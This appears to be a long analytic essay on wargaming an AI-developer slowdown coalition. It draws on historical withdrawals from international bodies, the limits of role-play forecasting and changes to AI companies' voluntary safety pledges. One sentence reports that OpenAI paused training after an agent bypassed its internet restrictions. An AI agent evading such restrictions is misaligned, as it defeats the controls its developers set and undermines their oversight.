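Most of the European teams in the Berlin game began by trying to win the leaver back, but Alder's orders require it to refuse every offer. In some runs, Alder could also be free to accept. The organisers should then record what the others offer and whether Birch later threatens to leave unless it gets the same. They should also record votes to strengthen inspections and transfers of points, since these would show the remaining teams cooperating more closely even if nobody else left.

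Running all six versions (the basic withdrawal, the control and the four in the table) twenty times each would take 1,200 people. A smaller study could start with the coin toss, because it changes only what players know, not the points.

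## What has happened when members left real coalitions?

When one state leaves an international organisation, the others usually stay. When others do follow, it is mostly after a powerful state has left. Governments have also given up on shared efforts without formally leaving them, so a coalition can keep its members and still lose much of its force.

### A century of withdrawals

The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, mainly using news reports (*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, 2026). Their count covers only organisations with a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, so it excludes the Paris Agreement on climate change and any pledge by a company.

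States are more likely to leave when their preferred policies have drifted from those of other members. They are also more likely to leave when their power is declining, since they can expect to bargain from a weaker position later. Nationalist and populist governments aren't systematically more likely to leave. Withdrawal is often a bargaining move, and by some calculations states carry out about 10% of their threats to leave. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, negotiated lower costs for itself and cancelled its exit before the waiting period ended.

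Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that a powerful state's exit makes other exits more likely, but that the vast majority of exits are one-offs. Both can be true because withdrawal is so rare. Suppose each of 49 remaining members normally has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaving in a given year, and a powerful member's exit triples that chance. The chance that at least one leaves that year rises from 5% to 14%, so nobody follows about six times out of seven.

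Members of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) supported it after one exit, but more of them left after another. The United States announced in 1995 that it would leave, which cost UNIDO a quarter of its budget. UNIDO cut staff and restructured, and Britain and Germany stayed because of the reforms. Switzerland and Denmark, which itself left later, promised extra money (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*). After Britain left in 2012, eight more states did so by 2017: Lithuania, New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia.

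Britain may not have caused the later departures. States that leave at around the same time may share a complaint, as whaling countries did when the International Whaling Commission banned commercial whaling, or they may leave as a bloc. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced on the same day in September 2025 that they would quit the International Criminal Court, according to Asia Experts Forum's *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book "Exit from International Organizations"* (2025).

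### Do organisations survive?

Of the 532 organisations in the 2024 study, 136 died. The exit of an average member made no statistically significant difference to the risk of death, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a 60% reduction to a sixfold increase. In the year after a founding member left, the risk was about five times as high. But founders may leave because an organisation is already failing, so their exit may not have caused the higher risk.

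Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also conclude that organisations survive longer after an economically powerful member leaves, but this result looks fragile. The estimated coefficient of −37 implies almost no risk of dying, and an estimate that extreme usually means that no organisation in the sample died in the year after such an exit. About 0.7% of organisations die in an average year, and the data contain 100 exits by powerful states, so there would be roughly a 50% chance of seeing no deaths in the following year even if those exits made no difference. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report mostly similar results over longer periods, but their case studies, such as UNIDO's reforms, are better evidence that the remaining members can recover.

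### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set the first legally binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions, but only for developed countries. Canada had promised to bring its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level over 2008 to 2012, but they were far above that level. In December 2011 it announced that it would leave. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, put the cost of complying at 14 billion Canadian dollars and argued that the protocol could not work without limits on the United States and China.

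The exit took effect in December 2012, about two weeks before the first round of targets ended. Under the protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next round, so the penalty had no effect on a country that would not take part in that round.

No other country formally left the Kyoto Protocol. Most members were developing countries, which had little reason to leave because they had no binding targets. Japan and Russia had said before Canada's announcement that they would accept no targets in the second round, and New Zealand made the same choice in 2012. All three remained members without new limits. Only New Zealand decided after Canada and so could have been following it, but it may have had the same objections to the protocol as the others. If Canada followed anyone, it was the United States, which had rejected the protocol in 2001.

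### The United States and the Paris Agreement

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Donald Trump announced the first exit in June 2017, but the agreement's rules delayed it until November 2020, and the country rejoined under Joe Biden within four months. Trump ordered the second exit in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The Independent reported then, in *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement for second time*, that the United States was still the only country to have withdrawn. Argentina had hinted at leaving but stayed.

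One explanation is that leaving offers other governments little. Each country sets its own target under the Paris Agreement, so a government that wants to do less can do so as a member. Asia Times credits this flexibility with keeping the agreement going when a member leaves. Voters may matter too. Stefanie Walter observes in *Brexit Domino?* (2021) that the first US exit did not create strong popular pressure in other countries to leave. Her work on Brexit suggests that a painful exit can deter voters elsewhere, while concessions to the leaver can encourage others to follow.

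Another explanation is that other powers stepped in. *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) studied 115 cases between 1945 and 2020 in which the United States withdrew from an international institution or stopped supporting it. Institutions were more likely to last when other powerful states belonged to them, or when they had substantial resources and legitimacy of their own. Heinkelmann-Wild also argues that an institution will struggle if it can't solve the problem it was created to address without the member that left. After the United States abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran, Iran stopped complying. The members of the Paris Agreement, by contrast, strengthened its provisions after the first US exit.

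The second US exit may be doing more damage. Gelles and Friedman (2026) report in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* that the European Union has softened its plans to phase out petrol cars, New Zealand has sharply lowered its methane target, and Canada has dropped both its consumer carbon charge and a planned cap on oil and gas emissions. Nepal's finance minister told them that when the United States withdraws, "other countries also retreat". That would be an example of political cover. But all these governments also had domestic reasons for their decisions, and we can't observe what they would have done if the United States had stayed.

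The collapse of the COP31 climate summit in Antalya in November 2026 is similarly hard to interpret. Governments adopted decisions on some separate topics but failed to agree on an overall political statement. According to The Korea Times' *Can climate diplomacy build on collapse of COP31?* (2026), James Fletcher, who led the Caribbean negotiators, blamed the lack of a major power that could bring opposing sides together. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, mainly blame the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned moving away from fossil fuels. Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action* points to the war in Iran and high oil prices, which had made many governments put energy security first.

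The absence of the United States can't fully explain why the COP31 summit in Antalya failed. The United States also stayed away from the previous summit, where governments agreed to triple the money for adapting to climate change, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). It attended the 2009 Copenhagen summit, the last one to fail in this way. In Antalya, the European Union held out for a stronger text rather than following the United States in leaving.

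### AI developers' pledges in 2026

AI developers have no binding agreement to slow down, so none could have left one. The closest events in 2026 were changes to voluntary commitments.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing potentially dangerous models, used to include a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. A new version, in force since 24 February, dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic had made the pledge alone and changed it openly, so it neither withdrew from a coalition nor defected.

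The new condition would still matter if a coalition adopted it, because only one developer at a time can have a significant lead over all the others. If every developer promised to pause only when it had such a lead, at most one would have to pause at any time, and none would in a close race.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside specialists who assess its models from inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by pledging to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Such a pledge is easy to keep until an evaluator objects to a profitable release.

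On 29 September both companies signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls and external auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). OpenAI had also announced a pause in training its most capable models that month, after an agent got around its internet restrictions (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). That pause was a response to OpenAI's own incident, so it doesn't show that the companies' pledges restrain them. Either company can still revise its voluntary commitments, as Anthropic did in February.

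### What a game should represent

If most runs of the slowdown game ended in a cascade, the historical record would be a reason to examine the game's rules, but not to dismiss the result. A developer that leaves an AI slowdown might gain a decisive lead over the others. States gain no such lead by leaving many of the organisations in the data, which deal with subjects such as timber, coffee or tourism.

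The size and role of the member that leaves should vary between runs. In the current design Alder always leaves, so organisers couldn't tell whether the other teams were reacting to any developer leaving or to Alder in particular. They could have Cedar leave in some runs, or make one team a founding member that the others look to for leadership.

Notice periods in the slowdown game should be longer than one turn. Most international organisations have a waiting period of six months to a year, which would be two to four turns. Teams that have left should also be able to return, because a player who knows that Alder may come back has less reason to leave in a hurry. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that the leaving state rejoined in 40% of cases, and in about half in their later work.

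A coalition that penalises its members needs a rule for what happens to a penalty when a member leaves. In the slowdown game, a developer that leaves loses its deposit, which is harder to escape than Kyoto's penalty. To compare the two, organisers could replace the deposit in some runs with a fine that members pay only if they stay. Organisers shouldn't assume that strong enforcement drives members away, because researchers disagree about whether more powerful organisations lose more members.

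In *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that other states become less likely to sign treaties with a state that has left, while its material losses are limited on average. The game's points don't include this effect on later treaties. A game could represent it by opening a second negotiation, perhaps over shared computing power, a few turns after the exit.

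The remaining members need some way to replace what they have lost. In 2017 Bloomberg Philanthropies pledged $15 million to the UN climate secretariat, to which the United States had contributed about $4 million the year before, but American influence in the negotiations has been harder to replace. The slowdown game could let Norland or Sudland pay for lost safety research, but make some contributions, such as access to Alder's data centres, impossible to replace.

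Teams should also be able to reduce their commitments without leaving the coalition. They could propose a looser cap or decline to renew the agreement when it expires, like the governments that refused new Kyoto targets.

Finally, the game may need to last longer. Its main measure counts departures through turn eight, which ends no more than a year and a half after Alder gives notice. A study that stopped that soon after Britain left UNIDO would have missed at least half of the eight departures that followed.

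## What can be learned from a game that does not predict?

A wargame can show that an outcome is possible, that a chain of events makes sense or that planners have overlooked a decision. If organisers run it many times under controlled conditions, it can also show that changing one condition changes how people play. None of these results gives the probability of a real-world event. Researchers disagree about whether role-play can forecast, and the best evidence that it can comes from experiments on ordinary disputes, such as one over nurses' pay.

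### Why designers don't call their games predictions

War on the Rocks describes wargames as exercises that generate qualitative insights about strategy, risk and decision-making. Gruetzemacher and colleagues present Intelligence Rising as a way to explore plausible futures. These claims are modest partly because a run follows a single path. If Birch's players had had five more minutes to negotiate, they might have stayed in the slowdown. Forecasting requires knowing how often each path would occur, which a single run can't show.

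The organisers also decide part of what happens in a game. Alder leaves in every withdrawal run of the slowdown game because its sealed orders require it to, so the number of times it leaves is not evidence of how real developers would behave. The same problem is harder to spot when an inject only makes leaving attractive.

Players have little at stake. A chief executive who takes her company out of a real agreement may lose contracts or her job, while a player loses only points. This could make players reckless, but it could also make them generous, because giving Birch a point to stay has no consequences for them outside the game. Coalitions in the game could therefore be either less or more stable than real ones, and readers can't tell which way to correct for the low stakes.

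Most players are not the people who would make the real decisions, and they have no lawyers, shareholders or civil servants to restrain them. Recruiting a real minister solves only part of this problem, because someone still has to play the rival government and, as Lawyers, Guns & Money (2024) puts it, "we don't know the enemy's mind".

A useful game may make the outcome it depicts less likely. If officials see a coalition collapse in the game over a badly drafted clause and then rewrite the clause, the real coalition may survive.

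### What a run can support

One run can show that something is possible under the game's assumptions. In the Singapore Agreement run of Intelligence Rising, the American player signed a revision without noticing that the revision dropped the ban on hacking. That mistake had little to do with the scoring, so real negotiators have reason to guard against it. China's victory in the same run depended much more on the rules.

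A run can also show that a mechanism is coherent, meaning that each step gives somebody a reason to take the next. Suppose Alder leaves and Cedar's players write that they now suspect cheating. They ask for an extra inspection of Birch, Birch refuses to protect its trade secrets, and Cedar gives notice. The move sheets record one way suspicion could spread. Another run might expose a gap in the theory, for example if Cedar's players think they would need Sudland's permission to leave. But a coherent mechanism may be rare or absent in reality, and the opposite story, in which Alder's exit brings the others closer together, is also coherent.

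Games are particularly good at revealing decisions that nobody has made. Norland's players might ask who keeps the inspection records of a developer that has left, and find that the agreement doesn't cover it. The organisers can check this by reading the agreement, so the discovery is useful even if the rest of the game was unrealistic.

However, a few runs can easily miss such a gap. If one group in ten would notice it, four runs have only a 34% chance of revealing it, and the organisers would need 22 runs for a 90% chance.

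To show that one condition changes play, organisers need the repeated, randomised runs that Goldblum and Reddie recommend. The result applies first to people like the players, under those rules. Extra runs of the same game don't show whether the result also holds outside it (external validity).

### The statistics of a few runs

Suppose that Alder's withdrawal spread to other members in four runs out of four. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the rate at which a result that extreme would occur only 2.5% of the time:

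p⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.40

The underlying rate in that game could therefore be anywhere from about 40% to 100%. Twenty out of twenty would raise the lower limit to 83%.

Similar arithmetic applies to events that never occur in the games. Intelligence Rising's facilitators report that no team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. If teams had that choice in 40 games, the underlying rate of delay could still be as high as 9%.

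Comparing two conditions takes more runs. Suppose that a withdrawal spreads in 60% of runs under one rule and 30% under another. A standard approximation for the number of runs needed in each condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 39

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The organisers would therefore need roughly 40 runs in each condition, or 800 players in the slowdown game. With ten runs in each, they would have just over a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference, so finding no significant effect would be only weak evidence that the conditions were the same.

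These calculations assume the runs are independent, but runs with the same facilitator tend to resemble each other. Suppose eight facilitators each run five games of one version, and differences between facilitators account for 20% of the variation in results. The 40 runs then provide about as much information as 22 independent ones. If every facilitator runs both versions equally often, this problem is largely removed from the comparison between versions.

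More runs reduce uncertainty about the game, but they can't show how closely it resembles the world. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that real developers would follow the first one to withdraw, and then learns that withdrawal spread in all four runs. If the reader thinks this result had a 50% chance of occurring if real developers would follow and a 10% chance if they wouldn't, the estimate should rise to 68%. But if the payoffs push players towards leaving anyway, the 10% might instead be 40%, and the estimate should rise only to 35%. The two estimates differ, even though the runs are the same, because the reader has less confidence in the game's design in the second case.

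### Green and Armstrong's experiments

The strongest evidence that role-play can predict decisions comes from Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three methods on six real conflicts with known outcomes. Armstrong and his colleagues had already collected many of the forecasts for four of the conflicts.

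Each role-player, usually a student, received one role and was told to adopt it before reading about the conflict. The players then formed groups, with one person in each role, and acted out the dispute until they reached a decision or ran out of time, typically within an hour. Each group matched its decision to one of a list of possible outcomes, which became its forecast. Other people read the same material and chose from the same list without role-playing. Some were students and other non-specialists using unaided judgement, and the rest were experts in game theory.

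On average, 64% of the role-play forecasts were correct, compared with 37% of the game theorists' forecasts and 28% of forecasts made with unaided judgement. Random choice would have been correct 27% of the time.

Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts and dropped one from the first study in which the opposing parties never interacted. The percentages of correct forecasts for the resulting eight conflicts were:

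| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players seek a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telecoms company bids for a smaller one | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers argue over buying new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
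| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did better than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. The most common role-play decision matched the actual decision in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common choice matched it in three. Few people had expected this. Before hearing the results, 77 academics, students and practitioners gave median estimates of 50% accuracy for game theorists and 40% for role-play.

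Interaction between the players seems to matter. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked people to think carefully about each party's role without acting it out, and this didn't make their predictions more accurate. Groups who interacted in the same nine conflicts were right 60% of the time. In RAND's crisis exercises, players can only guess how China or a developer would react. Those guesses look more like role thinking than role-play, so they probably deserve less trust than the reactions of people playing the other side.

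### What the critics dispute

Eight conflicts are a small sample. Taken at face value, seven successes out of eight give a 95% interval of 47% to nearly 100% for how often the most common role-play decision is right. Green acknowledges he can't show that the conflicts are representative. For six of the eight, researchers also compiled the list of possible decisions after the conflict had ended. This may have made forecasting in general look easier than it is, but it is less likely to explain the gap between the three methods, because they all used the same lists.

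Some of the criticism concerns the treatment of game theory. Erev, Roth and colleagues, and separately Goodwin, suggested that game theorists might do better on other types of conflict. Green chose the three new conflicts to match types that game theorists had tried to forecast. Game theorists' accuracy rose from 26% to 39%, but role-play reached 63%. According to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog summary of the debate, Gary Bolton objected to how Green tested game theory and argued that designing a role-play requires knowledge of game theory.

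The experiments also tested game theorists more than game theory. Of 558 people whom Green approached for the first study, only 21 sent forecasts. Five economics students rated the experts' explanations for signs that they had applied game theory, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. None of the experts appears to have built a formal model. In *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), Green replied that role-play was still preferable despite his critics' concerns. That is reasonable for a manager choosing whom to consult, but the experiments don't show how well a properly built model would do.

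Armstrong was not a neutral judge of this work. In his commentary *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), he recounts that he expected reviewers to reject Green's first paper, so with the editor's permission he told Green that the journal would accept it if he responded reasonably to substantive concerns. An independent replication would be more useful than another commentary, and Armstrong suggests that someone who favours game theory should repeat the study.

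For an article in Knowledge at Wharton, Armstrong wrote that role-playing gives the most accurate predictions in conflicts. That claim is hard to apply to a game about an AI coalition. Green's players faced disputes between existing parties, over a decision with three to six possible outcomes. The people who described the disputes could consult news reports and sometimes the negotiators. Someone describing a future slowdown has to invent the coalition's members, their interests and the technology. Armstrong also considers role-play especially suited to conflicts between two parties, and a coalition usually has more.

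Green's sessions were also simpler than most AI games, with no umpire, dice or injects to determine what happened. His hit rates are therefore a reason to take negotiations between players seriously, but they don't support forecasts that depend on an umpire ruling on whether a cyberattack succeeds or an AI system is safe.

### Realism, expertise and control

Researchers who use wargames as experiments usually want to know whether a condition, such as a new weapon, changes decisions. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) recommends wargames for studying rare events and subjects that are hard to observe. It emphasises their ecological validity, meaning that the setting resembles the one in which people would really decide. Researchers can develop or test theories by running their own games or using records of old ones. The old games may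 have been played by officials whom no academic could recruit, but governments decide which records to keep and release.

Realism and control often conflict, for the same reason that free-form games are hard to compare. In *Wargaming as a Methodology*, Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) argue that the immersive nature of wargames and the guild-like communities around them have often kept advances in social science out of the field. Some resistance to those advances is reasonable, because a well-controlled experiment may leave out what matters, such as a private deal between two coalition members.

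It is also unclear how much expertise players need. Wargamers generally value experienced players, yet Green got his results mostly from students. In the steel plant conflict, he gave the leading roles in eight groups to "natural leaders" and people with quantitative skills, and five of those groups chose the decision made in the real conflict. Five of the nine groups with randomly assigned roles also chose it. For the nurses' dispute, he recruited two groups of experienced managers, union negotiators and mediators. Neither group reached an agreement in an hour and a half of negotiation, but both correctly named the real outcome when asked what would have happened next.

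These samples are tiny. Students may also do well in a pay dispute because they understand what both sides want, and then do badly in a game about inspecting data centres.

Green's work and the experimental approach can support each other. A game might predict real decisions well on average but misrepresent the effect of inspections, or do the reverse. Researchers could test both by role-playing negotiations that are still under way, randomly varying one condition and recording the forecasts before the real parties decide. Green called for more research on unresolved conflicts.

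### How people misuse results

The most common mistake is probably to treat the share of games that end a certain way as the real-world probability of that outcome. If a coalition collapses in three games out of four, someone may soon write in a briefing that such coalitions have a 75% chance of failing. That figure would depend on the payoffs, the players and the number of turns, all of which the organisers chose.

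Frequencies from role-play can still be a useful warning. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. The estimated chance that the contract would be cancelled was 12% from unaided judgement and 42% from role-play. Agreement was the most likely outcome under both methods, but the contract was cancelled. The role-play gave the negotiators more reason to prepare for cancellation, although one case can't show that 42% was correct.

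A vivid run can also persuade people more than it should. Armstrong suggests that role-play's detailed picture of a decision would make its forecasts compelling to decision-makers. He counts this as an advantage, but a wrong forecast would be just as compelling. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that running Intelligence Rising greatly increased their own concern about an AI race, particularly the danger of direct military conflict. They may have noticed a real danger, but people who watch dozens of invented wars will probably also find war easier to imagine, whether or not it has become more likely.

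Decision-makers can also trust a game too little. Executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played how rival generators would behave in a new market, then ignored the result because it contradicted their beliefs. One of the company's managers later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future" and that ignoring it had hurt them. Companies rarely tell stories about role-plays they were right to ignore, so this one can't show how often such exercises succeed.

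Advocates can also choose the run that suits their policy. Suppose a coalition collapses in 30% of runs and a think tank runs the game five times. There is an 83% chance that the coalition collapses at least once and survives at least once. A treaty's opponent can then describe a collapse, and a supporter can describe a survival, without either saying anything false. Organisers can produce a similar distortion by stopping as soon as they get a striking result.

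Games for politicians are particularly risky because the players may return to work with strong impressions from a single session. Lawyers, Guns & Money recounts that two members of the US House of Representatives convened a bipartisan group of lawmakers for an evening wargame, which prompted Jacquelyn Schneider to set out the method's limitations. Lawmakers can learn from such a game which questions to ask, but they shouldn't base their votes on who won.

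### A reporting standard

League and Dawson write that most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed did not adequately measure statistical significance, account for errors and biases or run enough control games. Exploratory games don't need significance tests, but their readers still have to know where the story came from. A report on a coalition game should include:

- the research question and main measure, and the date on which the organisers fixed them;
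- the number of runs planned, started and completed, with a reason for every run left out;
- a list of the important events that shows whether a script, a player, a die or an umpire produced each one;
- the players' backgrounds, how the organisers recruited them and whether they had played before;
- counts and intervals in place of words such as "usually", along with the results of any control runs;
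- the rules, role sheets and anonymised move sheets, so that other people can repeat the game or challenge the analysis.

Publishing the last of these may be impossible when officials take part, but the organisers can at least publish the rules. The Hoover Institution is creating an open-source archive of wargames, according to PolicyEd, its educational site. It could also hold runs too uneventful for an article.

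A summary of the slowdown game, with invented results, might read as follows. The organisers ran 41 games with graduate students and excluded one because a player saw Alder's orders in advance. Alder's exit was scripted. At least one other team gave notice by the end of turn eight in 12 of the 20 withdrawal runs (60%, 95% interval 36% to 81%) and in 6 of the 20 control runs (30%, 95% interval 12% to 54%). If the exit made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 11% of the time. The study suggests that an exit may encourage others among players like these, but it doesn't estimate how often real developers would follow.

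That is less exciting than an account of the best run, but the organisers can publish that account too if they say how they chose the run.

### From turning points to forecasting questions

Forecasters can use a game's results to estimate probabilities that the game itself does not provide. The most useful result for them is a turning point, a decision after which otherwise similar runs went different ways. Suppose the coalition usually survived when Norland published its inspection findings soon after Alder's notice, and usually collapsed when Norland kept them secret. Forecasters could then estimate whether a real government would publish such findings, which may be easier to judge than whether the whole coalition would survive.

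A forecasting question needs an event, a deadline and an agreed way of deciding the answer. "Will the coalition hold?" has none of these. A better version would be "If a signatory gives formal notice of leaving the agreement before the end of 2028, will another signatory give notice within 180 days?" If no signatory gives notice before the end of 2028, the organisers cancel the question without scoring it.

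Developers have no binding slowdown to leave, so forecasters need substitute questions that they can settle sooner. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to host embedded evaluators, and forecasters could estimate the chance that one company will end the arrangement within six months if the other does. This resembles the withdrawal in the game, although giving up an evaluator is much less consequential than leaving a slowdown.

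Forecasters may think that a second exit is likely after a first only because both would have the same cause, so their answers to such conditional questions don't measure the effect of the first exit. Asking for the chance of an exit if the other member stays gives a useful comparison, but the difference between the two answers still includes the influence of common causes. The slowdown game removes that influence by randomly choosing the runs in which Alder leaves. Forecasters can therefore judge how likely the conditions are, while the game tests how one of them affects the players.

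Organisers could also test whether reading about a game improves forecasts by giving a report on the game to a randomly chosen half of the forecasters and comparing the two groups' Brier scores once the answers are known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who moves from 20% to 35% after reading the report improves their score from 0.64 to 0.42 if the event happens and worsens it from 0.04 to 0.12 if it doesn't. With only a few questions, luck would hide any real benefit, so the organisers would need to write dozens of questions that can be settled within a year or two.
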